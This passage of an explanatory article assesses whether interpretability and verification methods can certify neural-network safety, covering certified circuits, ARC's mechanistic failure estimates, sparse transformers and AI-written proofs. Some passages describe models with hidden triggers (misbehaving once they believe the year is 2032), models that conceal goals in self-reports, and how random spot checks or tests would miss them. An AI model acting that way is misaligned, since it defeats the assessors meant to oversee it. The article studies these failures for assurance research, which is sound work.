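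The certified circuits were smaller, and in image networks they were also more accurate. For the class "digital watch", the method dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists. In one large image network, average circuit accuracy rose from 83 to 95 per cent, while the full network scored 78 per cent. But *Certified Circuits* tests each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent, so the score doesn't show that the circuit distinguishes crocodiles from anything else.

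Neither paper certifies that a model is safe. Hadad and colleagues certify that a circuit behaves like the network it came from, so if the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the circuit will too. *Certified Circuits* certifies that a circuit doesn't depend on a few examples, but warns against treating such a circuit as a complete account of the model.

Stability can even mislead an assessor. If none of the example messages contains the email assistant's secret phrase, the method may certify that the neuron detecting the phrase is outside the circuit. The guarantee then means that the neuron would stay outside even if someone added a message containing the phrase to the examples.

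### Certifying the readable replacement

For language models, researchers often study sparse autoencoders or transcoders instead of the original neurons. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether the features these tools display stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. They tested small open models, with about 2 billion weights or fewer, from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen.

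For each sentence, they compared the 20 most active features before and after the change. Their measure divides the number of features that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one, so two lists of 20 that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the range across the autoencoders and transcoders they tested, averaged over layers.

| Change to the sentence | Overlap score | Leading features kept, out of 20 |
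|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.37 to 0.79 | About 11 to 18 |
| Several words | 0.18 to 0.62 | About 6 to 15 |
| Complete rephrasing | 0.13 to 0.54 | About 5 to 14 |

In the worst layer of GPT-2, a complete rephrasing left only about two of the 20 leading features in place. An assessor who approves or rejects requests based on these features could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two requests that mean the same thing. The researchers tested only some rewordings, so others could have a larger effect.

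The change may come from the model rather than the autoencoder, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing and the model may react differently to them. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the smallest rewordings. A stable list of features wouldn't be enough either, because an autoencoder that displayed the same harmless features for every sentence would get a perfect overlap score but be useless.

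Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier to check faithfulness separately. At each layer, they enclosed the internal states produced by a sentence and its rewordings in a continuous region. The verifier then proved an upper bound on the difference between the original computation and its replacement across that region. In an early layer of GPT-2, the autoencoder's error was provably below 1 for a typical sentence, but rewording a sentence could change the model's internal state by about that much. Later layers were worse. The researchers also found actual states with larger errors there, so the verifier's caution was not the only reason.

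When Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for one GPT-2 layer to keep the verified error small, the certified limit fell by about 90 per cent. Yet only two or three of the 20 leading features provably stayed among the leading ones throughout the region. They think this is probably because GPT-2 itself is fragile and the retrained autoencoder reflects that fragility more accurately.

The verifier can't yet cover a whole model. Linking the layers into one guarantee requires every possible output of each layer to lie inside the region verified for the next. The verified regions are too small for this, by a factor of about five at the retrained layer. They also come from sampled rewordings, so they may leave out states that other rewordings would produce. Even if every layer passed, the replacement might have no feature for something dangerous that the model represents.

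### Guarantees for a limited set of inputs

Some advocates of combining interpretability with formal verification conclude that assessors should stop asking for global guarantees, such as a proof that a chatbot never produces harmful text. They propose proving narrower claims that hold for every input in a stated, limited set, and only for those inputs.

Software engineers already verify parts of a system without verifying the whole. Gross, for instance, helped to verify code used for encryption on the web, which is worth doing even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash. For a neural network, engineers might similarly try to prove that an email assistant can't send a password in response to any message in a certain set unless the feature for user approval is active. After repairing a fault, they could try to prove that the repair works on every input in the set and changes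 nothing else there.

This approach would also reduce the problem of rival explanations, because any explanation that provably matches the network on the stated inputs would be enough. If the network had a second route to the dangerous behaviour on any of those inputs, an exact search would find an input that uses it.

The value of such a guarantee depends on who chooses the inputs. Suppose a network in a reactor reads three sensors, each with 1,000 possible values. It has a billion possible inputs, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject anything else, so a proof for those inputs covers everything the network will ever receive. A chatbot's developer could also reject every message outside the verified set, but that would block most of what people want to type. If the chatbot accepts those messages, an attacker can get around the guarantee by sending one of them.

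If the set is defined by the network's features instead of by the text, someone still has to show which real messages produce the required feature values. The short proof about the email assistant defined its set this way when it assumed that A and P were at least 0.9. It doesn't cover a message with the password in a photograph, because that message doesn't produce such values.

### Nobody has defined "harmful"

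Even with unlimited computing power, an assessor would have to state exactly what to prove. Gross and colleagues write their claims in the form

average of f(correct answer, network's answer) ≥ b,

where f is a scoring rule, b is the guaranteed score, and the average runs over a stated distribution of inputs. They note that this form can express any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. For the largest of four numbers, f is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody has written such a rule for whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

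One substitute is a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, a chatbot proven never to give an answer the classifier rejects could still give any of the other 1 per cent. Developers who keep training the chatbot until the proof succeeds may even push it towards those answers. Another substitute is a claim about the network's internals, such as "the feature for deception never affects the answer". That claim is precise, but its value depends on how accurately the label describes the feature.

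No rule based only on the text could be fully correct, because the same explanation of a chemical reaction may help a student or someone planning an attack. Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model in their programme for this reason. The proof would then depend on assumptions about who is asking and what they will do next. AI systems may take over writing proofs, but someone will still have to decide whether those assumptions are right.

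Narrow properties are easier to define. "No message to an outside address contains the stored password" is precise, but the assistant could satisfy it and still leak the password by splitting it between two messages. A stricter rule could forbid any four consecutive characters of the password, but it would also block some innocent messages, and the assistant could still describe the password in words.

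However, a developer might not need a proof about the network to enforce such a rule. A short conventional program could compare each outgoing message with the password and block any match. When a property is this easy to check, a filter may provide the same assurance with much less work. A proof about the network is more useful when blocking the output would itself be dangerous. For example, a network that steers an aircraft has to produce a safe command every time, so a filter that rejects an unsafe command must also supply a safe replacement.

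## Can it yield a failure probability where proof is out of reach?

If nobody can prove that a network steering an aircraft always gives a safe command, an assessor might still accept a well-founded estimate of how often it gives an unsafe one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to compute such estimates from a network's weights. Its researchers call them mechanistic estimates because they come from analysing how a network works instead of running it on examples. ARC hopes they will eventually work for much larger networks than proofs can handle and for much rarer failures than tests can detect.

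### Assuming independence until there is a reason not to

Mathematicians often make good estimates of quantities they can't calculate exactly. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below one million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

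The two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on then lower the estimate. The net effect is an increase of about 32 per cent, to roughly 8,250, compared with the true number of 8,169.

The first estimate relied on the presumption of independence, under which you multiply the probabilities of two events if you know nothing about how they are related, and revise the answer if you later notice a relation. The result can be badly wrong. The same reasoning predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in every pair is even. Until someone notices this, the method even assigns a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs, as Christiano and colleagues point out. Its probabilities account for chance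 but not for the possibility of an overlooked relation.

Such arguments are common in mathematics. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), mentions one that Erdős and Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, but finds little earlier work on formal rules for this kind of argument. Christiano and colleagues listed properties that such rules should have. For instance, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no method with all the properties they wanted.

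Multiplying probabilities is attractive for safety because the product quickly becomes very small. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a model that causes a catastrophe only if its output meets three conditions. If each condition is met once in a million runs, and the three are independent, all three are met together once in 10¹⁸ runs. Researchers could measure the three rates with a few million runs, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸.

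Now suppose that one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three conditions true. The real probability is then at least a billion times higher than the estimate, and a few million runs would almost certainly miss the phrase. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem in separately written programs that failed together. ARC's estimators would therefore also take an explanation of the network's structure, which ought to reveal such a connection between the conditions.

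### Passing a distribution through a network

Researchers can estimate a failure rate by sampling inputs and running them through the network one at a time. They can also estimate it mechanistically, by starting with a description of all the inputs and working out how each layer changes that description.

Consider a tiny network with two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two neurons compute

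z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂,

and turn negative totals into zero. The network adds their outputs to get s, and it fails if s is above 3.

Both totals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and they are uncorrelated. Setting negative values to zero gives each neuron's output a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The sum s therefore has a mean of 0.798 and a standard deviation of 0.826, so failure begins t = 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. If s followed a normal distribution, the network would fail 0.38 per cent of the time.

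It actually fails 1.8 per cent of the time, almost five times as often. A normal curve is symmetrical, but s can't fall below zero and has a long upper tail. We can correct for this using the skewness γ, which measures asymmetry and is 1.16 here:

P(failure) ≈ Q(t) + (γ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t).

Q(t) is the probability that a normal variable is more than t standard deviations above its mean, and φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t. The corrected estimate is 1.7 per cent.

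ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, repeats this kind of calculation at every layer. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and third-order ones measure asymmetry, including relations among three neurons. Cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so they show how a distribution departs from normal. The method keeps cumulants up to some order K and ignores the rest. A layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order combinations and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, so greater accuracy soon requires far more computation.

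### An early test on language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would rank a chosen rare token first as the next token, given random inputs. The true probabilities, measured with about four billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but each method had only about as much compute as 100,000 runs.

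Some of the methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if a trigger appears in one input in a million, researchers can put it in one input in ten and count each resulting failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. To find the inputs that made the chosen token more likely, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output.

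Another method split each of the model's final internal states into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, so 100,000 runs gave ten billion artificial states. Sorting the parts removed the need to check every combination. The simplest method fitted a normal distribution to the model's final scores.

Importance sampling did best, followed by recombining states. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Hilton explained in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), that this was because the distribution was roughly normal in the middle but not in the tails, which determine the probability of rare events.

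*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies a weakness in the recombination method, which assumes that the two parts of a state are independent even though the splitting procedure only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, but x determines x². In the language models, this mistake mainly led to overestimates. Importance sampling can instead underestimate the probability, because it gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no input that triggers the event.

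ARC kept working on mechanistic estimates because some triggers may be impossible to find. In Hilton's example, a model behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers might never write fake news convincing enough to fool it. But an algorithm that examined the model might identify three neurons that check different details of the news, and determine that the model misbehaves if all three are active.

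SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, is an extreme case. Christiano and colleagues treat the output bits as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so estimate that a random input gives 256 zeros with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If a model misbehaved only on those inputs, researchers who understood the mechanism could estimate its failure rate without finding any such input.

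### Competing with sampling

In 2025, ARC set itself a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic estimator can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same compute. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible to people. An assessor could therefore receive a failure probability without gaining any design-level understanding.

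ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is that an estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, and there is reason to expect an average of 0. An estimator then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on sampling would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, unless it had an explanation of why the other inputs should also give 1. Under the same rule, passing tests would not be enough reason to trust a model.

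The best results so far are for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks made only of ordinary neuron layers. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, sampling takes longer than their best method by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the usual ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero.

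They also tested the method on rare events by estimating how often a neuron's total would exceed 3 in networks with 256 neurons per layer. Using about as much compute as 5,695 sampled runs, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. That many sampled runs would usually include no such event. The method remained better than the alternatives for probabilities down to about one in 50 million.

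Trained networks are much harder. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of tiny networks for researchers to explain, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has ten weights and handles lists of two. ARC found that it makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal, and calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC also understood parts of a network with 432 weights, but could not use that understanding to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

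| Network | Weights | Mechanistic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 2 hidden layers | About 197,000 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower for the same compute |
| Random, 4 hidden layers | About 328,000 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| Random, 8 hidden layers | About 590,000 | Worse once the method includes fourth-order cumulants |
| Trained, lists of 2 numbers | 10 | Much more efficient |
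| Trained, lists of 3 numbers | 32 | About equal |
| Trained, lists of 10 numbers | 432 | No competitive estimate |

The comparison counts arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work on random networks, reports that the methods often take longer than sampling in practice because the researchers haven't optimised the code.

Random weights help because each neuron in a wide layer adds up many weakly related inputs, so its total is close to normally distributed and the higher-order corrections are small. Training can make a particular higher-order relation important. Suppose A and B are independent conditions, each true half the time, and C is true exactly when A and B agree. Any two of the three are independent, so every pairwise covariance is zero. But all three are true a quarter of the time, while a method that ignored third-order relations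 would estimate an eighth. A relation among 20 neurons would be far harder to find.

ARC compares its result to the first step in a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Nobody has done this for a language model. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that researchers can't use GPT-5.6's mechanisms to predict even how often it solves simple maths problems. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC researchers' work obsolete.

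### How the tail changes the answer

Even if the method worked on large trained networks, any very small failure probability it estimated would depend heavily on the method's assumptions. Suppose a network's safety margin varies from input to input, and the network fails when the margin falls below zero. Suppose also that researchers estimate the average margin to be six standard deviations above zero. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the failure probability is about one in a billion.

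If the standard deviation is 20 per cent larger than they thought, the average margin is only five standard deviations above zero, and failure is about 290 times more likely. The shape of the distribution can matter even more. The logistic distribution, for example, looks much like the normal distribution in the middle but has fatter tails.

| True distribution of the margin | Failure probability |
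|---|---|
| Normal, average six standard deviations above zero | About 1 in a billion |
| Normal, average five standard deviations above zero | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| Logistic, average six standard deviations above zero | About 1 in 53,000 |
| Normal, six standard deviations, plus a trigger in one input in a million that always causes failure | About 1 in a million |

The trigger in the last row would hardly affect the average or the standard deviation. If it lowered the margin to −1 standard deviation, the overall standard deviation would rise by only about 0.002 per cent. An assessor couldn't tell the first two rows apart with 10,000 test runs either, since both would almost certainly produce no failures.

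The difference matters for a widely used model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rare harmful outputs will occur when people query models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, the first row corresponds to about one failure a day and the second to about 290.

### Which inputs does the probability cover?

A failure probability also depends on how often each input occurs. The model that misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input is 256 zeros almost never fails on random inputs. But if an attacker somehow knew an input with that hash, the model would fail every time the attacker used it.

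ARC's proposed answer is to search for dangerous distributions of inputs, which is easier than finding a single dangerous input, and train the model to have a low estimated failure probability on them. In the 2032 example, testers who don't know which details would convince the model can randomise them. If ten details have 1,000 possible values each, only one combination in 10³⁰ might work. Sampling would never find it, but a good mechanistic estimate might still reflect the danger. However, when someone asked Hilton why such a distribution would represent the inputs a model receives later, he acknowledged that all adversarial training has this problem, since somebody has to think of roughly the right situation.

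There's no formula for what people will ask a chatbot in ordinary use. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer of ARC proposes learning the distribution of questions from samples and analysing only the model mechanistically. He reasons that training may have optimised the model to fool people, whereas nothing has optimised the data to do so. This distinction is sensible for homework questions, but it doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their messages to make the model fail.

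Hilton also agreed with a questioner that real failures could involve long interactions in which a model runs programs and reads the results. An estimator would have to cover the programs as well as the network, which he called "scarily ambitious".

### Could an assessor use the number?

If a failure is rare enough, nobody can directly check an estimate of its probability. Wu and colleagues used about 17 billion sampled runs to measure the true averages in their main experiments. In that many runs, a one-in-a-billion event would happen about 17 times, enough to measure its probability to within roughly 25 per cent. Measuring the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event as precisely would take 1,000 times as many runs. Researchers could plant failures with known probabilities in test networks, but they would still have to assume that natural failures are no harder to detect.

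ARC replies that a successful method would come with a mathematical guarantee of its accuracy, averaged over the randomness of training. That guarantee would limit the squared error, which isn't very informative about rare events. An estimator that always answered "zero" would be off by only a billionth for a one-in-a-billion failure. And a method that is accurate for most training runs could still be wrong about the particular model being assessed.

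Winer admits that an estimate based on a false assumption of independence "could have terrible performance". He argues that the assumption must then be false for some reason, which could be added to the explanation. If he is right, every serious error can be corrected in principle, but an assessor needs to know whether anyone has corrected it, and the estimate doesn't show this. The reason may also be impossible to find in the finished weights, because cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, so an assessor would need training records as well as the final model.

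Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate without proof if it converged on the right answer as computing time increased. ARC's method doesn't meet this standard yet. Wu and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic estimates can keep up with sampling as the permitted error shrinks for a network of fixed width. In narrow networks, including more cumulants sometimes made their estimates worse.

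Suppose researchers overcome these problems and report a failure probability of one in a billion. If the assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they have overlooked an important relation, and that the failure probability would then be one in 10,000, the overall probability is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

This is about 1,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Improving the estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the result. To get the overall probability down to about two in a billion, the assessor would have to be 99.999 per cent confident in the analysis.

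A high estimate of failure probability, say one in 1,000, would be easier to use. If it was for inputs that nobody had tested, such as news from 2032, the developer would have a good reason to examine the mechanism behind the estimate before releasing the model. But if it was for a kind of input on which the model had passed a million tests, those tests would show that the estimate was wrong.

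## Could more readable networks or automated research close the gap?

Proofs and failure estimates have worked best on small networks with a simple structure. Developers could try to train larger networks to have that kind of structure. They could also keep their networks as they are and have AI systems do the analysis, which might make it fast enough to cover a large model before release.

### Training with most weights at zero

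In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron uses nearly every input available to it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI trained transformers whose neurons have only a few connections each. The team started with a dense network. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

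The models learned from Python code. To measure how readable they were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it with everything else held at its average activation. This part had to reach an average error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The team then counted the connections in this part. Sparse models needed about a sixteenth as many as dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

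The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The main components have only 41 connections in total, so a researcher might be able to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

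Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging the output of an "opening bracket" detector over the text so far. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 everywhere else. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list has one opening bracket and averages 0.1, while a nested list has two and averages 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates them. But a nested list of 100 tokens averages only 0.02, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model and dense models of similar ability do make this mistake on long lists. A stray opening bracket in a comment can also lead the model to a wrong answer.

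Here the explanation predicted failures on new kinds of input, which is much of what an assessor wants from an explanation. But the components behind this circuit have about 1,500 connections, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. The team explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao treats the need to train a special model as a drawback worth accepting because the circuits are so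 clean.

The team would rather use sparse models to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. In one test with four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation type from double to single, then used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary. A bridged sparse model is also a kind of replacement model, so the dense model may still contain mechanisms that the sparse one lacks.

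### Do the small circuits describe the model?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) is a replication with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search could also find circuits for things the model didn't do. Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence about a girl had to continue with "when" and one about a boy with "is". About 30 components were enough to do this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten for the sensible version, which required "she" or "he".

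Drori also studied sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first character named. The searches used only sentences about one male and one female character, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. Many searches produced circuits that used this shortcut, which fails when both characters have the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of those same-gender sentences right, so it must have been using another method.

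Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The replication set removed parts to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. In a comment on the post, another researcher suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which parts outside it to remove. A circuit that passed would be less likely to work only because of which parts happened to be removed.

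In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify when the weight mattered, for example "the current word is *import* or *from*".

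To test a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function predicted it mattered. This had to undo at least 75 per cent of the damage from removing the weight completely, and keeping the weight only in the *other* places had to undo no more than 25 per cent. The function also had to pick out no more than half of the text, since one that always returned "yes" would explain nothing.

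| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the function | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages leave out the weights that are zero, which need no explanation. If we counted them, more than 99 per cent of the weights in the model trained on code would be "interpretable", but all the computation happens in the rest. Even a successful function only identifies when a weight matters, not what it does. Most of the functions depend on a single word or its immediate neighbours, so they would miss a weight that responds to, for example, whether a passage is about a person.

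An approach that takes less compute is to leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), each MLP layer of a five-layer story model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect any given token. When a language model described a neuron and used the description to tell active examples from inactive ones, it was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same prediction error. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The sparse model needed MLP layers eight times as wide as the dense model's to match its prediction error.

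For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", keeping only 11 neurons preserved 95 per cent of the probability the model gave to "eat". But removing only those 11 still left 20 per cent of the original probability, so other neurons could partly replace them. The attention layers are also no sparser than usual.

Models like this may be most useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers know exactly which neurons produced each output. Transcoders recovered these neurons' contributions with an average score of 0.71, and sparse autoencoders with 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. Special training may not be necessary for tracing some circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the ordinary neurons of language models give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders.

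### Turning a network into ordinary code

Max Tegmark of MIT and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed going further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A neural network would learn a task, AI tools would extract the algorithm it had learned, and the developers would run that algorithm as conventional code, with a proof that it met its specification. The developers could then discard the network, which would remove the problem of unexplained parts because only the extracted algorithm would be running.

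Researchers have extracted simple machines from networks since the early 1990s. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues automated a version of this for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their program, MIPS, looks for a regular pattern in the hidden states, replaces them with whole numbers, and searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output. It then writes these formulas as Python code.

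For example, a network can learn to add two binary numbers by reading their digits from right to left. Suppose its hidden states form two clusters, which we label s = 0 and s = 1. For digits a and b, the extracted rules might be:

- Write 1 if an odd number of a, b and s are 1, and otherwise write 0.
- Set the next s to 1 if at least two of a, b and s are 1, and otherwise to 0.

This is the method taught in school, with s as the carried digit. The digits a, b and s have only eight possible combinations. If the rules are right for all eight, they are right at every step, and so for numbers of any length. Testing the network on every pair of 20-digit binary numbers would take about a trillion runs and would not prove that it can add 21-digit numbers.

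MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks of this sort. GPT-4 solved 30 by writing the programs itself. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. The comparison with GPT-4 is out of date, but it points to a limit of the evidence. People can already write programs for adding binary numbers, while extraction would be most valuable for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen combined extraction with a more readable design in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). They restricted a transformer during training so that software could convert it directly into a Python program. Their models learned to sort short lists and pick out names in text, among other tasks. By contrast, the Python functions that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtained from a language model don't fit together into a program that could replace the model.

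Nobody has extracted a program with the general abilities of a large language model. If such a model relies on thousands of rules of thumb and a huge store of facts, the extracted program might be almost as long as the list of weights. A verifier could handle a long program more easily than a person could, but it would still need a specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) starts from the specification and has language models write both the code and the proof. This avoids extraction but only works for tasks that someone can specify.

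### Handing the analysis to AI

If each circuit takes a day, people could never explain a large model by hand. AI systems already do some of this work much faster. A language model wrote the functions for Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's weights, and Goodfire's agents described individual neurons well enough to write new texts that activated them.

Barez and colleagues also describe agents that choose their own experiments. If a model were hiding a gender bias, for example, an agent could train a probe to see whether the activations reveal a person's gender, turn the probe into a steering direction, and check whether the model uses that direction. It could find suitable layers and tokens without human help. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question a model, get explanations in their own terms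 and order corrections, but so far this is a research agenda.

Access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily help agents predict its behaviour. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the tools that gave no clear gain included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An agent that works only from transcripts may still be an excellent tester, but an assessor learns nothing about the mechanism from it. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to build internal tools that give agents a real advantage.

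An automated system can also make the same mistake millions of times. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of its explanations, such as 5 per cent, without knowing which ones have already passed other checks. This would give a good estimate of the average error rate, but it could miss rare errors. If 10 explanations out of a million hide something dangerous, the chance that a 5 per cent sample misses all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

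Barez and colleagues therefore also recommend planting features designed to fool the system, repeating the analysis with different language models, and testing some explanations by intervening on the network. In Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study, the share of weights that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on the language model used, although the sparse models always did better than the dense ones. Stronger language models explained more weights, so this kind of automation may improve as AI does.

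Developers could also ask a model to explain itself. Training can make these explanations more accurate, but a model may still invent a plausible account or conceal its goals. Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports can suggest hypotheses but can't establish that a model has no hidden objective.

### Cheap proofs about ordinary software

AI has made much faster progress with formal proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

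Software verification is also becoming much cheaper. It used to take experts years and was impractical for most projects. As recently as May 2026, Yao wrote that developers rarely used it for production software because of the cost. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three existing programs, with almost no human labour, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a larger project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used libraries.

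The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's report on the project (2026), the researchers automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the guarantees hold for a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

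Programs are easier to verify than networks because programmers write code for reasons that a proof can follow. If a program checks the length of a message before copying it, for instance, one argument covers messages of every length. An AI verifying a network would first have to discover why the computation works, and there may be no short reason. The number of possible inputs can't explain the difference, because the number of 100-token prompts for a language model has only about 470 digits, while the number of 64-megabyte inputs to a program has more than 150 million.

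The absence of crashes is also easier to specify than the absence of harmful answers, because people agree on what a crash is and nobody has an equivalent definition of a harmful answer. Claude could presumably prove that the software running a chatbot never crashes. But that software treats the weights as data, so it would run just as reliably with the weights of a dangerous model.

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, two of the researchers on the Anthropic project, also worked on the first compact proofs. An AI could now try far more proof strategies than they could devise by hand, and might find better explanations of a network as well as better proofs. But faster searching would not help if the network's small errors prevent any short proof from giving a useful bound.

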